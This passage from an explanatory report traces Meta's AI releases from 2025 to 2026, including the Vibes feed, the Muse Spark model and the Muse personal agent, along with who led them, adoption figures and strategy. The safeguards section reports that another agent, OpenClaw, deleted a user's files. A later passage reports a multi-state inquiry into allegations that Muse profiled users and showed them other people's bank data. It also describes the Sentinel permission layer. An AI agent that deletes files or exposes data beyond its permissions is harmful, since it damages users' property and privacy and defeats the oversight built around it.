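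Emily Dalton Smith, the subject of The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026), published the same month, had no reported role in the Meta AI app, though the headline could suggest that she had taken it over. She had been at Meta since 2015 and was head of product for "AI for Work", a programme to change how Meta's own employees worked. She had held that post for only about two months, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*, and agreed to stay until she and Bosworth had completed the handover to a replacement, whom Meta had not named.

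Coverage of these appointments does not mention a separate head of the Meta AI app, before or after Shah arrived. There may well be one, since companies often give a large app its own product manager without announcing it. Shah is the last executive below Friedman whom Meta confirmed in a role covering its AI products as a whole.

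## What was released, and who was responsible for it

Between September 2025 and September 2026, Meta added a feed of AI-made videos to the Meta AI app, replaced the model behind the assistant and launched a separate agent, Muse. Press reports directly link Friedman only to the video feed. Wang spoke publicly for the new model and Muse. The main clue to who ran the product work on those two is Meta's organisation chart.

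| Release | Date | Executive on record | Likely team, judging by the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes | September 2025 | Friedman | PAR |
| Muse Spark, the model | 8 April 2026 | Wang | TBD Lab |
| Meta AI, rebuilt around Muse Spark | April to summer 2026 | None named | PAR, under Friedman and Shah |
| Muse, the agent | 8 September 2026 | Zuckerberg announced it, Wang explained it | PAR, perhaps with the former Dreamer team |

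### Vibes

Vibes is a feed of AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app, with tools for making them. Meta launched it in September 2025, a few weeks after Wang put Friedman in charge of PAR. According to a press report, Friedman oversaw the launch and arranged a deal for image-generation technology. That report is better evidence of his responsibility than his place on the chart, though it did not come from Meta. Shah cannot have run the launch, because he started in November, and Hayes was due at Threads by mid-September.

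On 29 October, during Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said AI would add a third, very large body of content to social media, after posts from friends and then from creators, and he presented Vibes as the start of it. He said retention was "looking good so far" and use was growing quickly every week, but he gave no figures for either.

Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said people were generating more than ten times as much media in the app as before Vibes. She didn't give the starting level, and the figure counts what people made, so it isn't a good measure of how many watched. Some increase was almost certain once Meta added video tools to an app it had built around voice conversation.

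The assistant had more than a billion monthly users, the same figure Zuckerberg had used in June. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, had already passed 1.5 billion by the spring of 2025, according to eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly*. Zuckerberg told investors that use of Meta AI rose whenever Meta improved the underlying models, and that he was eager to get a frontier model into it. MSL's first model, a small one, reached the assistant five months later.

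### Muse Spark in Meta AI

Muse Spark replaced Llama in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai on 8 April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), MSL had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and deliberately made this first model small and fast. Users could now choose between an Instant mode for quick answers and a Thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before it replies. The assistant could also split a job among several subagents running at once. For a family holiday in Florida, one might draft an itinerary while another compared Orlando with the Keys and a third looked for things to do with children.

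The model could interpret pictures as well as text. A user could photograph a shelf of snacks and ask which had the most protein, or send a chart with a question about health. Meta had consulted physicians on that subject. The model could also write small websites and games from a description.

Shopping mode made the most use of what Meta already had, suggesting clothes, furnishings and presents based on what brands and creators post in Meta's apps. In May, Meta added second-hand goods from Facebook Marketplace, so users could see new and used items together, find them on a map and filter them by price, style or distance. A rival could match the search of online shops but could not easily replicate the posts and local listings.

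On 12 May, Meta began rolling out the new model more widely to Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, where it appeared in search bars, group chats and posts. The rollout also began on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada, with the more expensive Meta Ray-Ban Display to follow in the summer. In the app, people could interrupt the assistant, change language mid-conversation, or point the phone's camera at something and ask about it. Meta was also testing "side chats", which let a member of a group chat get a private answer based on the group's discussion.

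Investors liked the model more than reviewers did. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), which also noted that Meta was keeping the design and code private after years of promoting open models. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending on AI. But Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) described many of its abilities as "table stakes" for a new model that year, meaning that people could already get them elsewhere.

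Three weeks after the release, Meta reported double-digit percentage increases in engagement with the assistant, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On 29 July, Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the number of daily Meta AI users had risen 60% since the company rebuilt it around Muse Spark.

This is the best evidence that the new assistant was an improvement, but Zuckerberg did not say how many daily users Meta AI had before, so the 60% does not show how many people were added. Meta was also putting the assistant in front of more people during the same months, so some of the growth may have come from its position in the apps rather than from better answers.

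Bloomberg attributed the model to the researchers under Wang. Meta did not say in its announcement who was responsible for the assistant built on it. PAR had the Assistant and Voice teams, and Vishal Shah was responsible for putting Meta's AI into the other apps and the glasses, so he and Friedman very probably both worked on the release. The heads of the apps must have had a say too. Zuckerberg said in July that people used Meta AI in WhatsApp more than anywhere else. WhatsApp had just had a change of head, to Kunal Shah, who is a different person from Vishal Shah.

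### Muse, the personal agent

Meta prepared the model over the summer for work beyond conversation. It released Muse Spark 1.1, which was better at operating a computer and using other software, and then version 1.3 on 2 September. Wang told Axios in an interview that version 1.3 would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Meta called its agent Hatch internally, and Zuckerberg was trying out early prototypes.

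Zuckerberg announced the agent as Muse on Instagram on 8 September, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*. Americans could use it through its own app on iPhones and Android phones, at muse.ai or inside WhatsApp, and Meta said support for its glasses would come later. The basic version is free, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Wang expected the free version to be enough for "the vast majority of users" and said subscriptions would help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users.

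A user gives Muse a task or a longer-term goal in an ordinary chat. Muse makes a plan and works through it, opening web pages, filling in forms, writing emails or negotiating a bill. It carries on after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or it needs permission. It also remembers details from earlier conversations. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list and takes account of their friends' diets before sending dinner invitations.

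Muse can make purchases through Stripe's Link service, which creates a single-use card number so the shop never receives the user's real one.

### The safeguards and the complaints

An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money can do far more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. Axios mentioned that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email and then found that it had deleted files from her Mac. Meta's main precautions for Muse were a separate computer for each user and a second program between the agent and the internet.

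The computer is a virtual machine, a section of a server in Meta's data centres that behaves like a separate computer. It holds one person's agent, browser, data and login details, and Meta says no other user's agent can get into it. Muse can use stored passwords and payment methods but can't read them.

The second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse, so that Muse does not decide on its own requests. When Muse tries to do something that involves the internet or a connected service, Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. For example, if someone has let Muse read their email but not send any, Muse can search the inbox for a flight confirmation but needs approval to reply to the airline. Users can also limit a permission to one task, one purchase or a period of time, and review a record of everything Muse has done.

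Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving without reading, which makes the approvals useless. Sentinel therefore asks the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, while Muse goes ahead with low-risk work that the user has already authorised. The product's safety depends a good deal on which actions Meta treats as sensitive.

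Meta promised that Muse would not pass conversations or stored data to its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* contrasted this promise with Meta's history of building the world's largest behavioural advertising business. The promise did not cover model training, for which Meta can use people's requests unless they opt out. Meta planned a confidential version for later in 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the data, "so not even Meta can access it". The launch version apparently did not offer that protection.

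By late November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading an inquiry by several states into reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's data, including bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). These are still allegations, but if they are true, the fault is serious, because the separate machines exist to keep each person's data apart.

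Muse also depends on businesses that may refuse to work with it, and improving Muse would not get around such a refusal. The restaurant booking service Resy, for example, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

### How Muse and Meta AI fit together

Meta AI remained available after Muse launched. Meta AI answers questions, makes images and finds things to buy, mostly inside apps people already have open. Muse works in outside services on the user's behalf and has its own app, website and subscriptions. Both ran on Muse Spark at launch, which makes the names easy to confuse.

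The products overlap most in WhatsApp, where people can message either one. Someone planning a trip could ask Meta AI to compare destinations and Muse to book the trip, or ask Muse to do both. In July, Zuckerberg told investors that he expected people to deal with "multiple agents", so Meta may well keep the two separate. But if Muse becomes cheap enough to offer to everyone, most people probably won't want a second assistant that can do less.

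It is unclear whether one team runs both. PAR is responsible for consumer products made with Meta's models, which would put both under Friedman, and Shah's title, vice president of AI products, does not obviously exclude agents. But the Dreamer team, which Meta had hired to work on agents, may have reported directly to Wang. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor Axios's report on it credits Friedman or Shah. Wang's interviews are little help, because Friedman reported to him in the last structure Meta announced, so Wang could have spoken for Muse whichever of his groups had built it.

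### "Why the model is the product"

In October, Zuckerberg and Wang described an approach that leaves less room for a separate product group. They spoke to Stripe co-founder John Collison in an interview that Cheeky Pint published as *Muse Wonder* (2026), with a chapter titled "Why the model is the product". Muse Wonder is also the name of the larger model Meta released that autumn, which Zuckerberg called the company's first frontier model.

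"We're training the models end-to-end to be good personal agents," Zuckerberg said. He thought personal agents need a particular mix of skills, so Meta should train for them from the start rather than train a general model and leave its product staff to find uses for it. For example, Wang had concentrated early on the models' ability to understand images and video because it matters so much for what people do with Meta's services.

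Zuckerberg's own favourite use of Muse, as a mixed martial arts coach, is an example of what he had in mind. Muse picks out frames from video shot by cameras in his gym, examines his balance and hip position, and gives him advice in the one-minute break between rounds. When it took 30 seconds to respond, he told it to speed itself up. Muse wrote the code for all this, so nobody at Meta had to design a coaching feature. Zuckerberg said he had come to use the exercise to judge the product, and Wang replied that he hadn't known that.

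If useful abilities come mostly from training, then choosing the training data and tests is a product decision, and at Meta, Wang's TBD Lab makes it. Friedman's group would still decide how an assistant looks and where people find it, but the lab would make the most important choices before that group started work. Friedman already depended on the lab's models, and the lab was now training them with a specific product in mind.

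Taken literally, though, the slogan is wrong, and Muse is the best counterexample. It launched on the same family of models as Meta AI but is plainly a different product. The differences are the separate computer, Sentinel, the permissions, the payments and the ability to keep working for days. People had to design these features, which take up most of Meta's launch announcement. The slogan makes more sense as a claim about where the next improvement will come from. On that reading, Meta still needs a product group, but one that works closely with the people training the models, so it is less obvious why the two should have different heads.

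### Can Meta build products that people want?

Shortly before Muse came out, Siegler, the technology writer who had followed the NFDG deal, was impressed by how quickly Meta had returned to somewhere near the frontier. But he thought a product people wanted to use would matter more, and Meta's recent history made him sceptical. "When they can't buy, they've had trouble building products that actually resonate of late," he wrote in *Meta's Complicated AI Context* (Siegler, 2026). Meta had tried to get into agents by buying Manus, a start-up that makes one, until China blocked the deal. Siegler wondered whether Meta had controlled Manus long enough to copy what it needed.

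Muse had about 83,000 downloads on American iPhones after three days and reached second place in the App Store. Sunil (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*, called this a slower launch. Growth then picked up sharply, and the app had passed 5 million downloads by 1 October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, wrote that only 23 apps had ever reported uptake on that level. The comparison presumably concerns speed, since far more than 23 apps have 5 million downloads.

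The weekly figures are more useful than download counts, which reflect curiosity. Each week, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 21 October, about six weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The weekly figures are some weeks older than the account total, so dividing one by the other would not give a retention rate.

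These numbers are evidence against Siegler's view. Few new apps reach 3 million weekly users in their first month, and people had to choose to use Muse, while it was never clear whether the billion people who used Meta AI had chosen to. Collison suggested that Muse might even be the fastest-growing AI app so far, but his company handles Muse's payments and has an interest in its success.

Siegler's doubt, however, was about products that last, and six weeks is too short to settle that. Meta can also advertise a new app to billions of people at almost no cost, which helps much more with attracting sign-ups than with keeping users. If the team Meta hired from Dreamer had a large part in Muse, then Muse is also not a clear example of Meta building something by itself.

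Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's revenue in the third quarter was $64.6 billion, and 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day, which comes to about $6 a month per person. To match that from subscriptions alone, roughly three in ten Muse users would have to pay $20 a month. The actual share would have to be higher, because Americans and Canadians are worth much more to advertisers than the average user. Wang expected most people to stay on the free version, and Muse launched without advertising, so most of the money would have to come from commerce, which Meta was still only exploring in September.
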